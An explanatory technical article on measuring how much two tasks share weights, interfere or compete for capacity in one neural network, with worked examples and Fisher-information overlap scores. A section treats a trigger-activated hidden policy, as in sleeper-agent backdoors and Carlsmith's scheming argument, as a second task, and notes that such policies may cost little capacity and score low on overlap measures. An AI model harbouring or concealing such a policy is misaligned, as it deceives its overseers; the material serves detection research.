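# Measuring how much two tasks overlap inside one neural network

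## One network with two tasks

Task overlap is the degree to which two tasks depend on the same weights, units or directions of activation inside one neural network. A network that both translates French and writes computer code stores both skills in one set of weights, and ordinary training does not reserve some weights for French and others for code. The skills may rely on the same parts of the network, so that training on one improves or worsens the other, or they may be largely separate.

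The question of how much two tasks overlap usually comes up when engineers want one network to do many jobs. It also comes up in AI safety, when a network behaves well on ordinary inputs but has a second policy that it follows only under some special condition. An overlap measure might estimate how much that policy shares with the ordinary behavior and how much of the network's capacity it uses, provided that the scores reflect how much tasks help or damage each other.

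### Weights, losses and gradients

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which changes with every input. The weights change only during training. Units in the layers between input and output are called hidden units. A layer's activations over a set of inputs make up its representation of those inputs.

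A task, in the sense needed here, is a distribution of inputs together with the outputs wanted on them. Training needs a loss, a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from the wanted ones. For an output $\hat y$ and a wanted output $y$, a common choice is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat y - y)^2$$

The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction, over and over:

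$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. A step that improves task B depends only on B's loss, so it will change a weight that task A relies on heavily as readily as any other if B's gradient points in that weight's direction.

So it matters whether the network learns the two tasks together or one after the other. In joint training the trainer minimizes a weighted sum of the losses, which Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, write as

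$$L_{total} = \sum_t \lambda_t \, L_t(\theta_{share}, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_{share}$ are the weights that all tasks use, $\theta_t$ are the weights of an output layer (a "head") used only by task $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is how much task $t$ counts. Each training step is then a compromise between the tasks. In sequential training, the network learns A first and then learns B without seeing A's examples again, so its updates don't balance the two tasks. This usually causes catastrophic forgetting, which McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes as the new task's weights effectively overwriting those of the old one. Researchers had observed this by 1989.

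### Forgetting, transfer and interference

Forgetting is the rise in error on a first task while the network learns a second one after it. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, give a clean formula for it. Their network has one hidden layer and learns to imitate first one fixed "teacher" network and then another. If the switch from task A to task B comes at step $s$, and $\epsilon_A$ is the average error on A, forgetting after $t$ further steps is

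$$F_t = \epsilon_A(s+t) - \epsilon_A(s)$$

The most extreme case is a pair of tasks that contradict each other. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), task A requires output 1 for the input (1,0) and output 0 for (0,1), and task B requires the reverse. No setting of the weights can satisfy both, so a network that learns B has to forget A. Studies of longer task sequences often measure accuracy instead of loss. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) defines "backward transfer" as the accuracy on an earlier task after all training minus the accuracy right after the network learned that task, averaged over the earlier tasks. With two tasks, this is Lee and colleagues' formula with accuracy in place of error, so forgetting gives a negative number.

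Forgetting does not prove that two tasks conflict. *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2021) derives a case in which A and B have exactly the same target, yet performance falls after the second round of training because that round had too few examples. The effect disappears when both rounds have the same number of examples. The derivation holds for an idealized, very wide network, but the lesson seems to apply more generally. A rise in error after later training may reflect the quality of that training rather than how much the tasks overlap.

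Transfer is the gain that one task draws from the network's having learned another. Lee and colleagues measure it as the fall in error on the second task after the switch, $\epsilon_B(s) - \epsilon_B(s+t)$. This is easy to compute and suits their purpose, but a network that had never seen task A would also improve at B once it started to practice. They mention the alternative, a comparison with a network that learned B directly, and put it aside because it brings in further choices such as the starting weights. For questions about overlap the comparison is hard to do without. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, build it into their definition:

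$$T^{A \leftarrow B} = \epsilon_A - \epsilon_{A \leftarrow B}$$

The first term is the lowest test error the network reaches on A when it learns A alone, and the second is the lowest it reaches on A when it learns A and B jointly. A positive value is transfer. A negative value means that the second task did harm, and the size of the harm is the interference:

$$I^{A \leftarrow B} = \epsilon_{A \leftarrow B} - \epsilon_A$$

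Both quantities have a direction, since B may help A while A hurts B. In Lampinen and Ganguli's theory, a task with a weak signal can gain a lot from a strong-signal task that depends on similar input features. A task whose signal is already strong tends to do slightly worse unless the two tasks' features match very closely.

These formulas all depend on the network that learned task A alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, insist that it must be trained with the same learning algorithm, changing only the data by removing the other task's. If the comparison is instead with the best available method for task A, the difference mixes the effect of the second task with the difference between the two methods. Network size can also confuse the comparison. Lampinen and Ganguli's joint network has as many hidden units as the two separate networks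 combined, so competition for a fixed number of units hardly affects their result. Testing whether a second task takes up room requires keeping the size of the network constant.

A single difference in accuracy can also hide gains and losses on individual images. Suppose a network trained on A alone classifies 70 of 100 test images correctly, and a jointly trained one gets 63 of those 70 right and 9 of the other 30, for a total of 72. Zhang and colleagues would report three numbers: a performance gain of 2 percent, interference of 10 percent (7 of the 70 lost) and transfer of 30 percent (9 of the 30 gained). They trained small image classifiers of four sizes, from 29,000 to 1.8 million weights, on pairs of image collections. On one of the collections, Tiny-ImageNet, the smallest jointly trained networks did worse overall than their single-task counterparts but correctly classified some images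 that those had missed. The largest did better overall but got some images wrong that their counterparts had classified correctly.

Part of both image-by-image percentages would appear even without a second task, because two networks that differ only in their random starting weights also disagree about some images. The formulas do not subtract this part. The net difference in average error is less informative but does not have this flaw. From here on, "interference" and "transfer" mean the net quantities unless stated otherwise.

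Usage varies elsewhere. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes that "negative transfer" means mutual damage between tasks in work on joint training, damage in either direction in work on sequential training, and harm from old knowledge to a new task in work on fine-tuning. Some papers include gradients in the definition, such as *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018), which treats two examples as interfering when their gradients point in opposing directions. It seems better to separate the damage from its suspected cause, because they do not always occur together. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), a model trained jointly on mathematics and question answering lost some of its mathematical ability although the two tasks' gradients, taken over the whole model, stayed close to perpendicular throughout.

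### A second policy behind a trigger

The two contradictory tasks above become compatible once the input carries a mark that tells them apart. The network can then answer one way when the mark is absent and the opposite way when it is present. A concealed second policy has the same structure. It is a different way of acting that appears only when a trigger is present, and it is stored in the same weights as the main behavior, which is whatever the network does without the trigger. The trigger may be a fixed string of characters or something less definite, such as a situation the network recognizes. The main behavior and the second policy are thus two tasks in one network, and the definitions of transfer and interference apply to them unchanged.

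Researchers have planted such policies on purpose, for instance in the language models known as sleeper agents. Forgetting can be useful in these cases. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) uses further training to try to make image classifiers and other models forget their response to a planted trigger while keeping their ordinary skill.

The degree of overlap matters because of an argument that hidden dispositions reduce a model's capability. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this argument for "schemers", models that perform well in training as a means to gaining power later. Carlsmith argues that a schemer has to do reasoning that a straightforward model can skip. It must work out that good performance serves its aims, and it must keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it must avoid detection. He roughly estimates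 that in a network that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input, using ten steps to work out that good performance serves its aims would take about 0.1 percent of the computation. He thinks the disadvantage of this extra reasoning probably outweighs any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal, but also that both effects could be too small to distinguish from the random variation in an ordinary training run.

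These numbers are calculated from assumptions, not measured in a network. They also count only steps of computation, and a second policy might use up other resources. A model that stores the conclusion "do well in training" no longer has to derive it each time, but the stored conclusion may take up weights. The report also leaves open whether a schemer would do the training tasks as well as other models. If a model's values and abilities are closely linked, as they often are in people, a model that values the work may do it better than one with an ulterior motive. Carlsmith's counterexample is a spy who performs well for years in a government he despises.

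A policy triggered by a fixed string needs hardly any of this reasoning. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, an essay on the same family of arguments, treats computation as limited and counts a program as misbehaving if it uses some of that computation to misbehave on at least some inputs. Such a program can do most of the extra computation on the triggered inputs. On ordinary inputs it only has to check for the trigger, which could take very little computation if the trigger is a fixed string.

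The effect on the main behavior would then depend on how the two policies share the network. If they overlap heavily, the second policy might do almost no harm, because it uses units and weights that the main behavior needs anyway. It might also do a lot of harm, if the two policies require different values of the same weights. A policy with little overlap avoids that conflict but needs its own units and weights, and whether taking these harms the main behavior depends on how many were idle.

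### Four hidden units

A very small network is enough to make these possibilities exact. It has four hidden units with activations $h_1$ to $h_4$ and a single output, which both tasks use:

$$\hat y = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + w_3 h_3 + w_4 h_4$$

Only the four output weights learn, and the loss is half the squared error. Over the inputs of either task, each unit's activity averages zero and no two units are correlated. The tasks differ in how strongly they drive the units, as measured by the average of $h_i^2$:

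| Mean-square activity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Task B | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |

Unit 1 serves only A and unit 3 only B. Unit 2 is shared, and unit 4 is spare.

The gradient for weight $w_i$ on one input is $(\hat y - y)\,h_i$, the error times the unit's activity; Lee and colleagues' rule for output weights has the same form. A silent unit therefore has a gradient of zero and its weight stays put. Now suppose that the wanted output on task A is the one that the weights $a_1$ to $a_4$ would produce. The error on an input is then the sum of the terms $(w_i - a_i)h_i$. Squaring this sum and averaging over inputs removes all the products of two different units, because the units are uncorrelated, and leaves

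$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.64\,(w_1 - a_1)^2 + 0.36\,(w_2 - a_2)^2\right]$$

Task B has the same kind of loss, with wanted weights $b_i$ and with unit 3 in the place of unit 1. Let the network learn A perfectly and then B. Weight 1 does not move during the second stage, because B never activates unit 1. Weight 3 moves, but A does not notice. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) gives the general rule: if a change in a layer's weights, multiplied by the first task's activations, comes to zero, the layer's output on that task stays the same. Only weight 2 does any damage, as it travels from $a_2$ to $b_2$, and the forgetting is

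$$F = 0.18\,(b_2 - a_2)^2$$

With $a_2 = 1$ and $b_2 = -1$, this comes to 0.72. Joint training with equal weight on the two losses would leave $w_2$ at the midpoint, zero, where each task has a loss of 0.18. Training on either task alone would reach a loss of zero, so the interference is 0.18 in each direction.

If $a_2$ and $b_2$ are equal, however, forgetting and interference are both zero, and a network that has learned A already has the right second weight when it starts learning B. The activities in the table are the same in both cases. They show that the tasks share unit 2, but whether the sharing hurts depends on the outputs the tasks require from that unit.

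## Sharing weights, interfering and taking capacity

People use "overlap" to mean that two tasks depend on the same weights or units, that they interfere, or that one takes capacity (room in the network) from the other. Two tasks can easily overlap in one of these senses but not another, as a few changes to task B in the four-unit network show.

### Four cases

Task A drives units 1 and 2 as before, and its optimal weight on each is 1. The network trains on A and B jointly, and the two losses count equally.

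If B drives the same two units just as strongly and has the same best weights as A, both tasks reach a loss of zero. If B's best weight is instead −1 on both units, joint training again settles on the midpoint, and A's loss is ½(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.5. Units 3 and 4 stay idle in both cases, so B has not taken any capacity from A.

If B now drives only unit 3, the tasks share nothing, A's loss stays at zero, and unit 4 is still free. B occupies a quarter of the hidden units, but A didn't need them.

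For the last case, suppose also that A's target output has a further part, which follows an input signal with a mean square of 0.16, and that unit 4 can learn to follow only one signal. A network trained on A alone tunes unit 4 to this signal and reaches zero loss. But B also needs unit 4, to follow a signal with a mean square of 0.36 that never occurs in A's inputs. Giving the unit to A would lower A's loss by 0.08, while giving it to B lowers B's loss by 0.18, so joint training gives it to B. Unit 4 is then inactive whenever the network processes A's inputs, so a measure of shared units would return zero, even though A's loss is 0.08 higher than it would be in the same network without B.

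| Task B | Units shared | Interference with A | Units A lost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same units, same wanted weights | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same units, opposite wanted weights | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Separate units, room to spare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate units, no room to spare | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |

In one row of the table, the tasks interfere because they conflict over shared weights. In another, they interfere because the network lacks capacity. A low overlap score can rule out conflict over shared weights, but not a lack of capacity.

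The shortage does not depend on the odd assumption about unit 4. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derive it for a mixture of many regression tasks whose features all lie at right angles, so that no two tasks have a feature in common. One shared layer of width $N$ feeds a separate output layer for each task. If task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training data and its $j$-th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, the lowest total loss comes from keeping the $N$ features with the largest values of

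$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

A task's loss is then the summed strength of its features that the layer leaves out. Take a main task with 85 percent of the data and a second task with 15 percent, each with feature strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A layer of width 2 keeps two of the main task's features and none of the second's. At width 3, the second task's strongest feature ($u$ = 0.15) ranks above the main task's third ($u$ = 0.09) and takes its place, so the main task's loss is 0.11 higher than if it had the layer to itself. At width 4, the increase falls to 0.06, because the feature displaced is now the main task's fourth, which is weaker.

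Huang and colleagues confirmed the ranking in small networks that learned 32 such tasks. They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two artificial tasks mixed in, and only the larger models learned the rarer versions. They attribute this partly to gradients interfering less in larger models. In the language-model experiments, they tracked performance on the rare task but not whether learning it worsened performance on everything else, so that effect is still only a prediction from the theory.

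### Capacity as stored bits

Counting units works as a measure of capacity in a network of four units. In a large network, a single unit may serve many tasks to different degrees. Researchers have measured capacity in other ways, but these methods do not measure the same thing.

One approach is to treat the network as a storage device. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people and chose each attribute at random, so that a model could not guess one from another. A birth date, birth city, university, major and employer together carry about 47 bits per person. They used a trained model's accuracy to compute the minimum number of bits it must contain, then divided by its number of parameters, or weights. Models of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and GPT-2 models reached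 about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, one person's five attributes fill about 23 parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens, which contain no general pattern to learn. A string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount memorized is the difference between this number and the length of the shortest code for the string that the trained model makes possible:

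$$\text{mem}(x, \theta) = H(x) - H(x \mid \theta)$$

As the dataset grew, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. This is a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. On real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace those passages with general patterns. A full network can therefore still learn, but it loses some of the details it had stored.

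Measuring capacity in bits works well for a task that consists of facts, but less well for a skill, because a network may find a shorter way to do the same thing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on obscure facts and found that their scores predicted the size of 93 open models fairly well. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, whereas earlier work had found that reasoning ability at a given size improves quickly. Li concludes that networks can compress procedures but not facts. The scores can also be used to roughly estimate a model's size when its developer keeps that secret, but the error is about a factor of three in either direction, which is far too large to detect a second task that takes a tenth of the network.

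A network can store less knowledge even when it has room for more. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and the amount of useful knowledge the models stored fell by a factor of 20 when each useful fact appeared 100 times. With 1,000 repetitions it fell by a factor of only 1.3, so most of the loss at 100 repetitions came from too little training. Putting a special token in front of all the useful text reduced the factor of 20 to 2. This token works somewhat like a trigger because it separates two kinds of input.

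More training does not always help, though. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 10 to 25 percent of the training data, and its accuracy improved steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, the researchers trained the model 16 times longer, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and it still learned almost none. They explain that a network with limited capacity does best to use it where a little more would lower the total loss most, and below the threshold that is always the web text. Huang and colleagues' ranking of features follows the same logic. The result may differ from that of the junk experiment because web text always has something more worth learning.

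### Capacity as dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, count dimensions. A layer with $D$ units has $D$ dimensions, and each feature, meaning some property of the input, has a vector $W_i$ in that space. The capacity of feature $i$ is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, a whole dimension. Two equally long vectors that point in opposite directions have ½ each, and three spread evenly around a plane have ⅔ each. All the capacities in a layer add up to at most $D$.

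Here too, the best allocation of capacity depends on marginal value. The most important features get a whole dimension each and the least important get none. Those in between may share dimensions if they are sparse, meaning active on few inputs. In the small model that Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly, a feature with capacity $C_i$ and squared length $n_i$ adds $2n_i^2(1/C_i - 1)$ to the loss. This is zero for a feature with a whole dimension and $2n_i^2$ for one with half a dimension. They also call this interference, but it occurs between features and can arise within a single task.

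The definition assigns capacity to features, so calculating a task's capacity requires adding up the capacity of every feature it uses, and a feature that serves both tasks would be counted twice. This total would also miss the conflict in the case where the two tasks need opposite weights, because they use the same features in the same dimensions and differ only in the output they require.

Later work suggests that this kind of crowding can be quite harmless. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained a dictionary of 65,536 feature directions for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with a penalty on pairs of directions not at right angles. They then adapted the rest of the model around it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between the strongest penalty and none. The features far outnumber the layer's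 dimensions, so by the bound above the average feature still has only a small fraction of a dimension. But only 20 features are active at a time, so most of the small remaining overlaps have no effect at any one time. The experiment covered one kind of task in one model and did not add a second task.

### Effective parameters

Capacity can be measured from performance, as well as by describing what a network holds in bits or dimensions. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2023) defines a task's effective number of parameters in a shared network as the size of a network that would reach the same test loss on that task if it trained on that task alone.

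They trained over 200 translation models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on two language pairs at a time, and varied the share $p$ of training examples that came from a given pair. For every $p$, the loss on pair $i$ fell with the number of parameters $N$ as

$$L_i(N; p) = \beta_{p,i} N^{-\alpha_i} + L_\infty^{(i)}$$

where $L_\infty^{(i)}$ is the loss that remains at any size. Changing $p$ altered only the factor $\beta_{p,i}$. Setting this loss equal to that of a single-pair network with $N_{\text{eff}}$ parameters gives

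$$\beta_{p,i} N^{-\alpha_i} = \beta_{1,i} N_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha_i} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \left(\frac{\beta_{1,i}}{\beta_{p,i}}\right)^{1/\alpha_i}$$

A task's effective fraction of a model does not depend on the model's size $N$. Huang and colleagues' ranking implies something similar for wide layers, if feature strengths fall off at the same rate for all tasks.

For translation out of English, the pairs neither helped nor hurt each other much. A pair with share $p$ did about as well as it would have in its own network of size $pN$, and German did no better alongside French than alongside Chinese, although French is much closer to German. Small shares were an exception. With 5 percent of the examples, German had over 15 percent of the network, more than three times its proportional share. For translation into English, the factor was more than six, and the pairs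 clearly helped each other.

Effective fractions can therefore add up to more than 1, so they should not be read as shares of the weights. In the four-unit case where the same weights on the same units are best for both tasks, each task effectively has the whole network. The fractions also depend on $p$, which the trainer chooses. Fernandes and colleagues used abundant data and trained almost to convergence, so model size was the main limit on performance. The laws they had fitted to two language pairs also worked well for models with three pairs, but the researchers tested only translation.

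*ATLAS* (2025) separates the effect of capacity from the effect of data. Its scaling law for a model that learns $K$ languages from an amount of data $D$ has a size term $AK^{\phi}/N^{\alpha}$ and a data term $BK^{\psi}/D^{\beta}$. The size term is the same as for a single-language network with $N K^{-\phi/\alpha}$ parameters, so a positive $\phi$ means that the languages compete for capacity. A negative $\psi$ means that they help each other by reducing the data each one needs. Both can happen at once, and a single effective parameter count would mix the two effects.

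### From a rise in loss to a share of the parameters

Fernandes and colleagues fitted whole curves, which takes many models. A rougher version needs only two networks of the same size, one that learned the main task alone and one that learned the second task as well, if the shape of the curve is available from elsewhere. Write the main task's loss as

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-a}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no increase in size would remove, and $R = AN^{-a}$ is the part that a larger network would reduce. Suppose the second task costs the main one as much as the removal of a fraction $f$ of the parameters would. The loss then rises by

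$$\Delta L = A\,[(1-f)N]^{-a} - A N^{-a} = R\,[(1-f)^{-a} - 1] \approx a R f$$

and so $f \approx \Delta L / (aR)$. With the illustrative values $a = 0.3$ and $R = 0.5$, a rise of 0.0015 means that $f$ is 0.0015/0.15, or 1 percent. For larger rises the exact form is better:

$$f = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\Delta L}{R}\right)^{-1/a}$$

A rise of 0.05 gives 27 percent by the exact form and 33 percent by the approximation.

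The accuracy of the result depends on $a$ and $R$. Huang and colleagues cite an exponent of about 0.46 for one well-known scaling law, which would make the rise of 0.0015 equivalent to 0.65 percent. $R$ is harder to estimate because nobody observes $E$ directly. If $R$ were 0.3, with the original $a$, the answer would be 1.7 percent. Their law also has a term for the amount of data, $B/D^{\beta}$, which cancels only if both networks are trained on the same number of examples of the main task. If examples of the second task replaced some of those examples, part of the rise in loss from having less data would be mistaken for lost parameters.

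Noise is probably the larger problem in practice. When Fernandes and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their fits, they assumed an error of 1 percent in each measured loss, which they call conservative. At a loss of 2, that error is 0.02, equivalent to about 12 percent of the parameters under the formula. Detecting an effect of 1 percent of the parameters would require a much more precise comparison, probably with several training runs of each network.

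It is also not always clear what $N$ should count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that laws based on the total number of parameters failed for translation models, because enlarging the part that processes the source sentence had a different effect from enlarging the part that generates the translation. Some language models use only a fraction of their parameters on each input. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted these models' factual knowledge better than the number used on each input. The effect of losing 1 percent of the parameters may therefore depend on which ones are lost.

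Even a precise value of $f$ would only give an equivalent loss of parameters, and the actual cause could be something else. If A and B needed opposite weights on shared units, the formula would show lost parameters even though B took no unit from A. Transfer lowers $f$. If the second task helped the main one as much as it crowded it, $f$ would be zero, and if it helped more, $f$ would be negative. The smooth curve can also miss sudden losses. Gu and colleagues found that, for a fixed mixture, knowledge of the biographies jumped from almost nothing to most of them once the model passed a certain size. If a network just above such a threshold lost a few percent of its capacity, it could lose a whole body of knowledge while its average loss hardly changed.

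A small second task may not noticeably raise the main task's loss. Suppose the second task is to remember the five attributes of each of 20,000 invented people. At 47 bits per person and 2 bits per parameter, this fills about 470,000 parameters, or 0.05 percent of a network with a billion parameters. If the network has no spare capacity, then with the same $a$ and $R$ the main task's loss would rise by 0.00007. A comparison that can only detect rises of 0.0015 or more would miss this, even though the network had stored almost a million bits for the second task.

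## Overlap of Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a network's outputs change when its weights change. Computing it separately on each task's inputs shows which weights each task is sensitive to, and an overlap score compares the two results. This method needs only one network, whereas estimating lost capacity from a rise in loss needs two, one of which never learned the second task.

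### Sensitivity and curvature

For an input $x$, a network with weights $w$ gives each possible output $y$ a probability $p_w(y \mid x)$. The Fisher information matrix is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\left[\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

The inputs come from the task, but the outputs are samples from the network's own probabilities, not the correct answers. Each weight has one entry on the diagonal,

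$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

and the other entries describe how pairs of weights act together.

The matrix predicts how far the output probabilities move when the weights move by a small amount $\delta$. If the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is the yardstick, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{w+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

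Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, give this formula without the factor ½, which makes no difference when comparing weights.

The same matrix approximates the curvature of the loss, meaning its second derivatives, near a minimum. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain why. Differentiating half the squared error twice gives two terms:

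$$\nabla^2 L = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \hat y\,\nabla \hat y^{\top}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y - y)\,\nabla^2 \hat y\right]$$

The first term is the Fisher matrix if we treat the output $\hat y$ as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The second contains the network's error on each input, so it shrinks as the fit improves and is zero when the fit is perfect. Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. Since the loss has zero slope at a minimum, a small move $\delta$ away from the minimum raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$.

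In the four-unit network, the derivative of the output with respect to weight $w_i$ is the activity $h_i$, so the diagonal Fisher entries are the mean-square activities: 0.64, 0.36, 0 and 0 for task A, and 0, 0.36, 0.64 and 0 for task B. The approximation is exact here because the output is linear in the weights. If training on B moves weight 2 from 1 to −1, A's loss rises by ½ × 0.36 × 2² = 0.72, the same amount of forgetting as in the first calculation.

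Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used this to protect old tasks. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to task B's loss for moving weights that matter to A:

$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{A,i})^2$$

Here $w_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on A, and $\lambda$ sets how much A counts. In the four-unit network with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is identical to A's loss, so EWC reaches the same solution as joint training without using A's examples again.

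### The overlap score

Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted to know whether EWC gives each task its own weights or lets tasks share them. They scaled both tasks' Fisher matrices to unit trace, so that the diagonal entries of each sum to 1, and computed the Fréchet distance $d$ between the scaled matrices:

$$d^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\hat F_1 + \mathrm{tr}\,\hat F_2}{2} - \mathrm{tr}\sqrt{\hat F_1 \hat F_2}$$

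The overlap is $1 - d^2$. A network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal. With $f_{1,i}$ and $f_{2,i}$ for the scaled diagonal entries, the formula becomes much simpler. The first two traces add up to 2, which leaves $d^2 = 1 - \sum_i \sqrt{f_{1,i} f_{2,i}}$, and so

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{f_{1,i}\,f_{2,i}}$$

The score is 0 if no weight matters to both tasks and 1 if the two sets of entries are proportional. In the four-unit example, the entries already sum to 1 and only unit 2 contributes, so the overlap is √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.36.

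The paper also writes the distance in a second form, which lacks a square. For diagonal matrices it should read

$$d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\hat F_1^{1/2} - \hat F_2^{1/2}\right\|_F^2$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The example then gives ½(0.8² + 0.8²) = 0.64, and again an overlap of 0.36. Without the square the answer would be 0.43, and two tasks with no weight in common would score 0.29 instead of 0.

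The score is 0.36 whether the tasks need the same weight on unit 2 or opposite weights, so it does not distinguish harmless sharing from sharing that causes forgetting.

### Shuffled digits and noisy weights

To test the score, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks with six hidden layers of 100 units to recognize handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. A second task used the same images with some pixels shuffled in a fixed random order. In one version they shuffled a central square of 8 × 8 pixels, about 8 percent of the image, and in the other 26 × 26 pixels, about 86 percent.

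When the shuffled square was small, the two tasks depended on similar weights in every layer. When it was large, overlap was low in the early layers and rose toward the output. This is expected because shuffling changes how the inputs look but not the ten possible answers. The early layers have to process two kinds of image, while the later ones can reuse the step from recognized shape to digit.

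The experiment shows that the score responds to a known difference between tasks, and does so in a plausible part of the network. It compares the score with the number of shuffled pixels but not with any loss in accuracy, so it does not show that the score predicts interference. The networks were also trained with EWC, which discourages changes to the weights that task A relies on while the network learns task B. Some of the separation in the early layers may therefore come from EWC.

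A different experiment in the same paper tested the Fisher diagonal itself. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout, added random noise to its weights and recorded its score over ten full games, with new noise at every time step. The agent scored higher when the noise followed the inverse of the Fisher diagonal, so that weights with little Fisher information received more of it, than when all weights received noise of equal size. The diagonal therefore carries some information about which weights matter. But noise restricted to directions in which, according to the Fisher information, the output should not change did as much harm as the inverse-Fisher noise. The researchers found the same pattern with other games and concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

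This can happen, for example, in a network that multiplies its input by two weights in a row, $\hat y = u v x$, with both weights at zero. The derivative with respect to $u$ is $vx = 0$, and the derivative with respect to $v$ is $ux = 0$, so both weights have zero Fisher information. Yet moving both to 0.5 changes the output from 0 to $0.25x$. Fisher information describes only the effect of very small changes, and noise or further training can move weights much further. The agent's Fisher information also came from a limited sample of game situations, so a weight needed only in rare ones could have seemed unused. For both reasons, an overlap near zero is weaker evidence of separation than the formula suggests.

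### Size, confidence and joint effects

Scaling to unit trace discards information about how much each task depends on the network in total. Suppose task B drives its two units a tenth as strongly as before, so that its mean-square activities fall to 0.0036 and 0.0064. Its Fisher information falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, but the overlap after scaling is still 0.36. If the best weight on unit 2 is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, joint training now gives a weight of 0.98 instead of 0, and A's loss falls from 0.18 to 0.00007. So a second policy that hardly affects the main behavior could get the same score as one that affects it severely.

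The network's confidence also distorts the score. When there are only two possible outputs, the Fisher information that an input contributes is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. Scaling to unit trace would correct for this if the network were equally confident on all inputs. But if it is undecided on 1 percent of a task's inputs and 99 percent sure on the rest, and the inputs are otherwise alike, the undecided ones supply about 20 percent of the task's Fisher information. The overlap then disproportionately reflects the weights behind the hard cases, and a response that the network gives with near certainty, as it might to a fixed trigger, contributes very little.

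The low value is correct in the sense that a slight change in a weight barely alters the network's answer when it is 99 percent sure. But a large change can do far more harm than the Fisher information predicts. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.42, but the true value is 4.5.

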